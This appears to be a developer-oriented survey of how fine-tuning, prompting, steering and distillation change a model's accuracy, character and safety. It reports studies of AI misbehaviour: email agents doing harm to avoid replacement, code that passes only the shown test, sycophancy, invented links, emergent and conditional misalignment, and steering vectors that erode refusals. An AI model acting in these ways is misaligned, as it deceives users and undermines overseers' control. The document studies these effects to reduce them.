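Training on known facts alone did no such damage, so the new facts were the cause and not SFT as such. Changing only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation allowed the model to learn the new facts and keep most of the old. It penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, which the researchers saved after one pass over the known facts. Leaving out a rescaling of the probabilities, the loss is

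$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $q_t(v)$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, $p_t(v)$ is the probability under the current weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the copy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model in training gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37.

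The damage was smaller with ordinary training data. After Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 general instructions and replies, its accuracy on known facts was only 2.6 points lower than before training, though 7.4 points below the highest level in any run. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below that peak, and the model's replies were no less helpful.

New facts learned in SFT seem to interfere with similar facts the model already knows. In one experiment, researchers taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and it made more of them as the number of invented facts grew. When random identifiers replaced the city-like names, a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. If SFT did its harm by teaching the model to answer whether or not it knows,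 both kinds of facts should have done about equal harm. But the experiment counted only errors on facts the model had known, so it couldn't detect whether the model had also become more likely to guess when it didn't know.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that even a little new knowledge markedly increased errors when every training example of that type was new to the model. Even a dozen frank replies about café licences could therefore increase factual errors if they all cite rules the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists further controlled studies that found the same kind of harm in long answers and in general instruction data.

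A developer who trains for character can avoid most of this, because candour requires no new facts. The frank replies can use figures from the user's own plan, and the application can supply any other necessary facts in the context.

There is less direct evidence about DPO, and its effect on factual knowledge probably depends on why the preferred replies were chosen. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) chose them for accuracy. It sampled ten replies from the model for each prompt, scored their factual claims with an automatic checker, and built 3,700 pairs in which the preferred reply was the more factual one. Since the model wrote both replies, such pairs needn't teach it anything new. Choosing replies for their pleasing manner can make a model less accurate. Goodfire's preference-trained model, for example, learned to offer links that were almost all invented. If a larger model writes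 the preferred replies, they may contain facts that the smaller one doesn't know, which is the same problem that SFT has.

### Capability scores after character training

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas they had trained into small models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and MMLU covers exam subjects such as law and medicine. WinoGrande and HellaSwag test common sense, and ARC tests school science.

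| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Malicious | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
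| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Malicious | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| **Gemma 3 4B**, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Malicious | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

The paper concludes that character training does not degrade capability, and that only the malicious persona caused notable reductions. This is mostly right for the two benign personas. Of their 30 scores, 24 moved by less than 3.5 points, and the average change was slightly positive. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 6.8 points with the flourishing persona and by 7.3 with the loving one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so these drops are at least four times the standard error of the difference and are unlikely to be due to chance. A loss of truthfulness is especially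 unwelcome in the flourishing persona, which tells hard truths.

Qwen also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande with both benign personas, and almost 8 with the malicious one. It's hard to see why a change of character would improve common sense. All five benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, and training may shift those probabilities without changing what the model would say in conversation. The same caution applies to the losses on TruthfulQA.

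Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9 with the malicious persona. That persona's constitution calls for plausible advice that misleads people, so, as Maiya and colleagues suggest, the model may still have known many of the answers it got wrong. They don't report the benchmarks for prompted or steered personas, so we can't tell from the table whether a prompt would have lowered the score less.

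### Warmth by training and by prompt

Two groups have compared training a model to be warm with prompting it to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the results. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Scores on MMLU and school maths hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those two benchmarks would probably have approved the warm models despite the rise in errors.

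The researchers then gave two of the original models a system prompt with the same instructions to be warm. Errors rose again, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. When users stated a false belief, the prompt raised errors by up to 14 points on Qwen 32B and 12 on Llama 70B. The side effect appeared even though the weights hadn't changed, because some of it apparently comes with warmth itself. People who are trying to be kind often soften the facts, and a model that imitates their kindness may well imitate the softening too.

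To check that SFT in general wasn't the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the same two models on cold, concise rewrites of the conversations. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This is encouraging for the café assistant, whose tone is closer to cold than to warm.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the root cause. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and often more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82 to 55 per cent with the original replies and to 59 per cent with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute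 the damage to the mismatch between the long, chatty training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

Both groups could be right, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on much larger models with about a tenth as many conversations. With that setup, the data alone may have done little harm, which would make the effect of warmth easier to see. A developer training a small model on a large data set should worry about the choice of conversations as well as their tone.

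Training on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests caused much less damage. This result may overstate the benefit, because many of the examples came from the benchmarks' own training sets. A version of Llama whose tone varied with the subject also lost 11 points on a programming test.

Shi and colleagues found that prompts had erratic effects on accuracy. The warm prompt from the earlier study reduced GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73 to 62 per cent and roughly halved Llama 3.1 8B's medical reasoning score, from 43 to 22. But it raised Llama's school maths score from 39 to 65, probably because its detailed instructions encouraged the model to work through the sums. A prompt that asked for warmth in emotional matters and directness in factual ones kept GPT-4o mini's maths score within about a point of its baseline and gave the model its best trivia score. So a developer may be able to remove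 a prompt's side effect by adding a sentence to it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's character on subjects the training data didn't cover. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. According to the summary in *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), training a model to write insecure code led to harmful, deceptive or anti-human behaviour in conversations unrelated to programming. Later researchers produced similar effects by training on bad advice, and found that a small share of such data was enough to make a model much less truthful.

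A developer is unlikely to train on insecure code deliberately, but may have bad examples without knowing it, as Ai2 did when its automatic grader preferred some harmful replies. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried to predict how far the effect of such examples would spread. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them on others. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of replies that show the behaviour in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another subject. The two shares approximately follow

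$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope $b$ shows how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. As an invented example, take $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.6$. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions would then do so for about 54 per cent of questions on home repairs. With a slope of 0.3, the figure would be 42 per cent.

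For each pair of subjects, the models fell close to a single line, whatever the training settings. Predictions for a model the researchers had left out were less accurate. The line accounted for a median of 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy but only 67 per cent in unsafe advice. A developer can use the line as a rough warning, but should still test other subjects directly.

Using a LoRA adapter instead of full training hardly changed the slope, so a small adapter is no protection by itself. Training only the last three layers helped more. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than full training in all ten pairs of subjects.

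Models that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often on other subjects, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. If candour spreads in the same way, training on a fairly narrow set of frank replies could make a model candid on many subjects. This is a guess, because they trained models only towards flattery. Their result more clearly supports checking the training data for flattering replies, even on subjects the product rarely covers.

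### Harmless data and the choice of loss

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether training on good answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems, changes a model's character. They compared six training methods on the same data, including SFT and DPO. KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty similar to the one in self-distillation. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference for good replies over bad ones to the SFT loss. Another method, inoculation prompting, asks for unwanted behaviour in some training prompts, in the hope that the model won't show it unasked.

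The researchers measured character by how often each model agreed with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With Llama 3.1 8B and the maths data, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At that scale, SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting clearly increased agreement. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no measurable change at any amount of training. Most methods left scores for truthfulness, bias and toxicity largely unchanged.

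The café assistant fine-tune described earlier uses 500 examples of 800 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens in a single pass, so a modest project can reach the range where these changes appeared. But repeated maths exercises are unusually narrow training data, and a few more points on a questionnaire don't show that users would find the assistant nastier. A developer with access to the training code could easily add a KL penalty as a precaution, since Kaplan and colleagues found that a similar penalty also protects factual knowledge.

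The evidence that these losses protect against attacks is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that SFT and DPO models became easier to trick into harmful replies as training went on, and that ORPO and the KL penalty limited this. Yet when they averaged over all amounts of maths training, attacks succeeded most often against the KL-regularised models, at 11.5 per cent, compared with 8.5 for SFT and 6.8 for ORPO. On their other three data sets, the success rates for all six methods were between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with margins of error of nearly 2 points.

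### Training on a model's own output

A developer may fine-tune a model every few months, partly on the previous version's replies, which could strengthen an unwanted trait each time. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, then trained each new version on its predecessor's output.

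With SFT, each round restarted from the original model, and the traits mostly persisted or faded. When a trait did grow, the growth was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in one model that started from 24 examples of it, but with two more examples it faded almost to nothing. With DPO, traits grew reliably when each round continued from the latest weights, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. Growth usually made replies less coherent as well, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emoji.

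Developers should therefore keep the original model and restart from it whenever they retrain. These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, which caused ChatGPT's goblin habit.

### Safety under prompts, examples and steering

Methods that don't change the weights can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 25 personas built from the Big Five personality traits, some of them narcissistic or manipulative. They assigned each persona with a system prompt, with the same prompt plus five harmless sample exchanges, and with steering. They then sent about 380 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the unsafe replies.

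| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

With no persona, Llama gave unsafe replies to 3.3 per cent of the requests. A persona prompt raised that rate about fivefold on average, and steering raised it nearly nineteenfold. On the other three models, plain prompts led to the most unsafe replies. These averages include personas that few businesses would want, so an assistant with a candid persona would probably give fewer unsafe replies.

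A pleasant persona can still produce unsafe replies. One of the 25 personas was highly conscientious and agreeable. When Llama received it as a prompt, 3.8 per cent of its replies were unsafe. When the researchers steered Llama towards the same traits, 81.8 per cent were unsafe, the highest rate for any persona on that model. The replies were coherent and on topic, so the classifier wasn't being confused by garbled text.

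The researchers' partial explanation is geometric. Other work has found a direction in a model's activations, here called $r$, that goes with refusing requests. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the activation's position along that direction to

$$h'\cdot r=h\cdot r+\alpha\,(v\cdot r)$$

If $v\cdot r$ is negative, steering makes refusal less likely. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from refusal more than any other trait vector, although the word suggests someone who follows rules. At a quarter of the strength, steering produced fewer unsafe replies overall than prompting did, but the order of the personas from safest to most dangerous was still largely reversed, so excessive strength doesn't fully explain the reversal.

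The examples made a large difference on Gemma and Llama and a small one on the Qwen models. Part of the benefit was unrelated to personality, since neutral sample exchanges with no persona slightly lowered Llama's rate of unsafe replies, to 2.8 per cent. A developer with a persona prompt could add a few ordinary, harmless exchanges and measure whether refusals improve.

Personas that were dangerous as prompts on one model tended to be dangerous as prompts on the others. The prompt results didn't predict what steering would do, so a developer who tests a persona as a prompt and then ships it as a steering vector has to repeat the safety tests. The study didn't include fine-tuned versions of the personas, so it doesn't show whether training would be safer than prompting or steering.

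Steering can also affect the quality of work in ways the trait's name doesn't suggest. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models while they answered school questions, and had another model mark the answers from 0 to 1. On Qwen3 4B, steering towards humour lowered the average mark by 0.42, but steering towards seriousness or factual accuracy lowered it too. Some of the answers contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. Qwen3 32B showed no significant loss, so larger models may be less affected, although gpt-oss-20b's marks fell sharply with some traits.

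Losses were greater for essays and literary interpretation than for factual science, and judging a business plan is arguably closer to interpretation. Steering also changed how the models marked other people's work. When Wu and Henriksson steered gpt-oss-20b away from evil, the average mark it gave rose by 0.23. A café assistant steered towards kindness might overrate a weak plan while still sounding sensible.

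### Who the side effects reach

A user who asks for a warmer tone affects only their own conversation. A developer's system prompt goes into every conversation, so if it makes the assistant agree with false beliefs, it does so for every user of the product. The same is true of a steering vector that is always on. Those users are affected even though the weights haven't changed, but removing the prompt or vector ends the problem for new conversations.

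Changing the weights matters more when several products share a model. Suppose the café company also uses its model to calculate payroll. A prompt or vector for the assistant has no effect on the payroll requests. The company can limit a fine-tune to the assistant too, by attaching the LoRA adapter only for the assistant's requests or by sending only those requests to a hosted tuned model. Damage from the fine-tune reaches all the products' users only if the company replaces the shared model with the tuned one.

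Even when fine-tuning has limited side effects, they are harder to correct than those of a prompt. If a prompt asking for warmth makes the assistant careless with facts, a developer can reword it, but restoring knowledge that training has weakened usually takes another training run.

Whichever method they choose, developers should run the same checks before and after the change, covering facts the original model knew, false beliefs stated by unhappy users, and harmful requests. The checks don't need to be enormous, because with 500 questions each time, a rise in errors from 15 to 22 per cent is nearly three standard errors and would rarely occur by chance alone.

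## Using a working prompt to train the model

A developer who has written a good prompt and later decides to fine-tune can use the prompt to produce the training data, so the work that went into it isn't wasted. Suppose the café assistant is candid in short conversations but less so in long ones. The developer can collect the replies it gives with the candid system prompt, then train it to give the same replies without the prompt. *Open Character Training* used a prompted teacher model in this way.

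### Context distillation

Researchers call this method context distillation. It has four steps:

1. The developer collects messages like those the assistant will receive.
2. The model answers them with the system prompt in its context.
3. The developer removes the replies that aren't good enough.
4. The developer deletes the system prompt from the remaining examples and trains the model to give the same replies to the users' messages alone.

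In the simplest version, the fourth step is ordinary SFT. A fuller version also copies the probabilities that the prompted model gave to words it didn't choose. The prompted model, with its weights frozen at $\theta_0$, is the "teacher", and the model in training is the "student". For a system prompt $s$, a user's message $u$ and a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, let

$$q_t(v)=p_{\theta_0}(v\mid s,u,y_{<t}),\qquad p_t(v)=p_\theta(v\mid u,y_{<t})$$

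be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ at position $t$. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

averaged over all the replies. The inner sum is the same KL divergence as in self-distillation, but here only the teacher sees the system prompt.

Suppose a reply begins "Your plan is". For the next word, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to "risky", 0.2 to "inspiring" and 0.1 to a third word. The student starts at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the divergence is $0.7\log 7+0.2\log 0.25\approx 1.08$. After training moves the student to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.10. SFT on one reply would have used only the word sampled from the teacher, not the teacher's probabilities for all three words.

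Askell and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt, fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, took up context and computing every time they used it. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect as prompting with it. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64. Similarly, training on the sentence "Name the most serious weakness first" would mostly make a model more likely to write that sentence.

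The researchers compared teacher and student on general text, not on replies to users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the method. Half the text came from the model's original training data and half from Stack Exchange, and the researchers stored only the teacher's 50 most probable tokens at each position. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many, but not all, of the tests in the 2021 paper. People who chatted with the models seemed to slightly prefer the full prompt.

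Other researchers soon used distillation to train models in more than manners. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes letting a model reason step by step, then training the same model to give its final answer without the intermediate reasoning. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Choi and colleagues distilled short prompts in 2022, including some that defined a persona.

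### Letting the student write

A student trained only on the teacher's replies may do poorly when continuing its own. In use, it might open with "What a lovely idea", which the candid teacher rarely wrote, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from that opening. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the reply and the teacher corrects it token by token.

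Ye, Dong and colleagues applied this to prompts in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). The student answers without the prompt, the teacher reads the same answer with the prompt, and training reduces the divergence measured in the other direction, $\sum_v p_t(v)\log\big(p_t(v)/q_t(v)\big)$. This version mainly penalises words the student uses too often. With the starting numbers above, the divergence is about 0.91, all of it due to "inspiring".

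The tests covered two kinds of system prompt that an earlier method had optimised, one for answering medical exam questions and one for spotting abusive text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Distilled from teacher's replies | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
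| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Abuse, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Abuse, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Abuse, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In every row both distilled models beat the prompt they learned from. This is surprising, since the method only trains the student to imitate. The most likely reason, which Ye and colleagues give for similar results elsewhere in the paper, is that the student was trained on many questions of the same kind and the prompted model wasn't. In those other experiments they also kept whichever saved version scored highest on the test, which favours the trained models. They didn't compare distillation with SFT on the correct answers, so the study doesn't show that a developer who already has good answers should distil a prompt instead.

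Accuracy on the medical task was 56.8 per cent when the teacher was frozen, but 50.0 per cent when its weights changed along with the student's. On-policy training also did less damage to performance on other tasks than training on the teacher's replies. When the researchers distilled the prompt about abusive text into a small Qwen model, its medical accuracy was about 4 points higher with on-policy training.

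Although these tasks have right answers and a character doesn't, the method should still suit candour, because the teacher needs only a prompt that works. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaces the written prompts with "soft prompts", sets of numbers learned separately for each task, before distilling them all into one model. People can't read soft prompts, so this gives up one of the main advantages of starting with a written prompt.

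### When the prompt has faults

Distillation copies what the prompted model does, which may differ from what the developer wanted. In the example above, a student that matched its teacher perfectly would still call one plan in five inspiring. Distillation also copies the prompt's side effects. Askell and colleagues found that their prompt slightly reduced accuracy on a word-prediction test, and that accuracy was reduced by a similar amount after they distilled it. If a developer distilled one of the warm prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, the student would probably also learn to agree with more false beliefs.

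The objection is correct that distillation copies the prompted model's faults into the student, but a live product's system prompt already applies to every conversation. Distillation mainly makes a fault harder to remove. The developer should therefore check the prompted model for side effects before distilling, while a correction still takes minutes, and repeat the checks on the student. Filtering the replies in step three helps with faults that somebody has noticed.

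Some known faults are too common to filter out. If the candid prompt makes every reply curt, removing the curt ones would leave nothing to train on.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to train on such data. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, here "Be curt", and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction can then account for the curtness in the data, so training puts less pressure on the model to become curt in general.

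This could work because the instruction already makes the curt opening likely, which leaves training little to change. Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then lowers its SFT loss from 1.61 to 0.11. If the opening is a single token, the push that training gives to its score is $1-p$, which falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In each, the training data taught both a useful skill and a fault.

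| Model | Fault in the training data | Result with suitable inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, base | Code that passes only the test shown | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Most of the lost accuracy regained |
| Gemma 2B | Agreement with whatever answer the user proposes | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse arithmetic |
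| Qwen 2 7B, base | Abusive replies from Reddit | Less abuse, slightly more persuasive replies |

In the coding test, two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better than it had been before training, even though every training example involved cheating. The method also worked better than training normally and then adding a corrective instruction, such as a request for general code, when the model is in use. Unrelated instructions were much less effective, so the benefit didn't come only from changing the prompt between training and use.

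Wording mattered a great deal in the arithmetic setting. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. A developer therefore has to name the exact fault, and flattery may be two or three separate faults.

Developers can compare candidate instructions on the original model before paying for a training run. Instructions that brought out the fault more strongly in that model generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. This didn't hold for the base Qwen model, which didn't follow the instructions to begin with.

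In preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues, the protection from inoculation prompting seemed to weaken with longer training, and two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked. Inoculation prompting also did not limit the changes in character that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured after training on harmless data.

A more serious risk is that the model learns to show the fault under certain conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that restoring the inoculation phrase, or a similar one, can bring back the bad behaviour. As a repair, it tests training the model to reply as it normally would even when the phrase is present.

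If the café assistant's developer inoculated against flattery with "Praise the plan whatever its faults", a tired user's request for gentleness might be similar enough to that phrase to bring the flattery back. The tests for overrides should therefore include the inoculation phrase and several milder versions of it.

### The gap between the instruction and the reply

Context distillation and inoculation prompting seem to rest on the same principle, that a model learns from the difference between what the prompt requests and what the reply shows. In distillation, the developer generates replies using a prompt that asks for candour, then deletes that prompt before training. The model learns candour because the replies are more candid than those it would produce without the prompt. If the prompt stayed in place during training, the model would learn little candour from them. In inoculation,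 the developer adds a prompt requesting a fault that the replies contain, so that the model learns less of the fault.

An experiment on reply length measured this effect, which the researchers call window shifting. They trained GPT-4.1 on 500 replies at a time, after adding a short instruction about length to each prompt. Let $L_{\text{data}}$ be the average length of the training replies and $L_{\text{asked}}$ the average length that the instruction produced before training. The change in the model's own replies was roughly

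$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}\approx\left(\frac{L_{\text{data}}}{L_{\text{asked}}}\right)^{1/2}$$

When the training replies were a quarter of the requested length, the model's replies became about half as long. The same fairly short training replies could even make the model wordier if the instruction had asked for even shorter ones. Four other models showed similar slopes, though two had more scatter.

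The length experiment suggests that training on frank replies under an instruction to flatter would gain little. With the most contrary instructions, the model largely stopped adjusting the length of its replies to what the user asked for. The variation in length across requests (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.81 to 0.29, whereas training without any instruction left it at 0.89. When the researchers asked the trained models for the shortest replies, training with the best contrary instruction had cut their length by 19 per cent and training without any instruction by 20 per cent. In a second experiment, on cheating in code, the choice of instruction made almost no difference to the trained model. A developer who wants maximum candour should probably train on frank replies with no added instruction and then use a prompt that asks for candour.

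### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied a counterpart to inoculation that uses activations. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait while the model is training, so that at the chosen layer

$$h'=h+\alpha v\ \text{ during training},\qquad h'=h\ \text{ in use}$$

with $v$ pointing towards the fault, for example curtness. The vector supplies the curtness that the training replies show, so the weights don't have to. When the developer removes the vector, the model should be less curt than it would have been after ordinary training. As Wichers and colleagues point out, this is inoculation prompting with a change to the activations in place of a change to the prompt.

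Preventative steering pushes the model towards the fault it is meant to prevent, which is reasonable because the steering is turned off before anyone uses the model. Ordinary steering would push away from curtness in every conversation, which often makes a model less coherent. The developer can also adjust $\alpha$ more finely than the wording of an instruction, and the training data contain no phrase that a user could repeat by accident.

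The method needs a training program that can alter activations, and a vector that represents the fault and little else. If the vector for curtness also partly represents candour, training with it switched on could also keep the model from learning candour.

### When no prompt works

The second objection to treating prompting as a first stage is that distillation needs good replies to copy. If no prompt makes the model candid, the prompted model's replies will only be more flattery, and prompting before distilling won't work.

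The success rate doesn't have to be high, though. If 2 per cent of prompted replies are good, collecting 500 good ones takes about 25,000 attempts. At the GPT-6 Luna prices given earlier, generating them costs around $10, plus the cost of judging them. The developer should check which messages the good replies answer, because most may be responses to plans so bad that any model would object.

If the model almost never follows the prompt, a larger model may be able to. Ye and colleagues had a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters write notes on solving maths problems. Smaller models could do worse with the notes in their own context, but they improved when distilled from the larger model with the notes in its context. If no larger model can follow the prompt, people have to write the training replies.

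Even when prompting fails, it leaves test messages, including those on which each draft of the prompt failed, and rejected replies that can be used for DPO. Askell and colleagues note that expert examples can be paired with a model's own samples when no comparison data exist, so one person's frank reply and the model's flattering one already make a pair.

The third is a written description of the behaviour, which can itself be training data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that discussed such a description, then fine-tuned them on example conversations. In one test, two models learned the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and it went on to favour cheaper art and transport. The other had been trained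 on documents that attributed them to pro-American values, and it gave more pro-American political opinions.

The café assistant's data are ambiguous in the same way. From five hundred frank replies about cafés, the model could learn to be frank in general or just to be negative about cafés. A description that explains why frankness matters could help it learn to be frank.

The researchers also tested models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning cut harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, cut it only to 48 and 14 per cent. The documents ran to 41 million tokens, so the method suits organisations that already train models seriously. A smaller step is to record the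 reasons for each instruction while writing the prompt.

### Optimising prompts and weights together

Several groups have tested whether optimising a prompt and then fine-tuning beats doing either alone. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that require two searches, school maths, and identifying irises from measurements. A program chose worked examples for the prompt, and the prompted model answered the training questions. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on the answers that led to correct results, leaving out the optimised prompt.

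The researchers tried three combinations of prompt optimisation and fine-tuning, and one of them gave the best score in seven of the nine cases. Optimising the prompt and then fine-tuning beat prompt optimisation alone in only three cases. On the iris task, which had just 50 training examples, adding fine-tuning cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 79.3 to 44.0 per cent. Optimising the prompt again afterwards restored it to 79.3 per cent.

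The same study gives better support for optimising the prompt before fine-tuning. Doing both in that order beat fine-tuning alone in all eight cases that allowed a comparison. The ninth allowed none because Llama 2 7B classified no irises correctly without an optimised prompt, which left no correct answers to train on. It classified 56.7 per cent correctly with an optimised prompt.

Newer methods alternate between improving the prompt and training the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) interleaved reinforcement learning with a program that rewrites the prompt after reading the model's attempts. On three tasks, this matched the best result of reinforcement learning alone in a third to about 70 per cent of the training steps, then exceeded it. The eventual gain, estimated by fitting curves to the results, was 3 to 8 points. At equal performance, the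 changes to the weights had also altered the model's behaviour up to 70 per cent less, as measured by KL divergence. This fits the case for prompting first, because training doesn't have to change the weights for anything the prompt can handle.

In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) got mixed results with their version of that method on small Qwen3.5 models. It beat both training with an unchanged prompt and a search without training on maths and chess puzzles, but lost to both on questions that required searching Wikipedia. The search without training had more freedom because it could rewrite the whole harness, meaning the prompts and the code that runs the model's tools and decides when it stops. Alternating this wider search with training did best on all three tasks, beating the better single method by 8 to 10 points. It also beat one long round of training followed by one long search.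 None of the studies in this group tested personas, and all the main tasks had answers that a program could check.

On the Wikipedia questions, searching for a better harness matched the best result of training with about 6 per cent as many attempts by the model, not counting the search's own computing. Kim and colleagues recommend a short search as a diagnosis before any long training run. On maths, the search alone reached 0.42 per cent accuracy, while training reached 15.42 per cent. The untrained model kept running out of space before it gave an answer, and no change to the harness could prevent this. After a little training, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised the share of properly finished answers by 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 points before training. A developer whose prompts have all failed may therefore find that some of them work after a short fine-tune.
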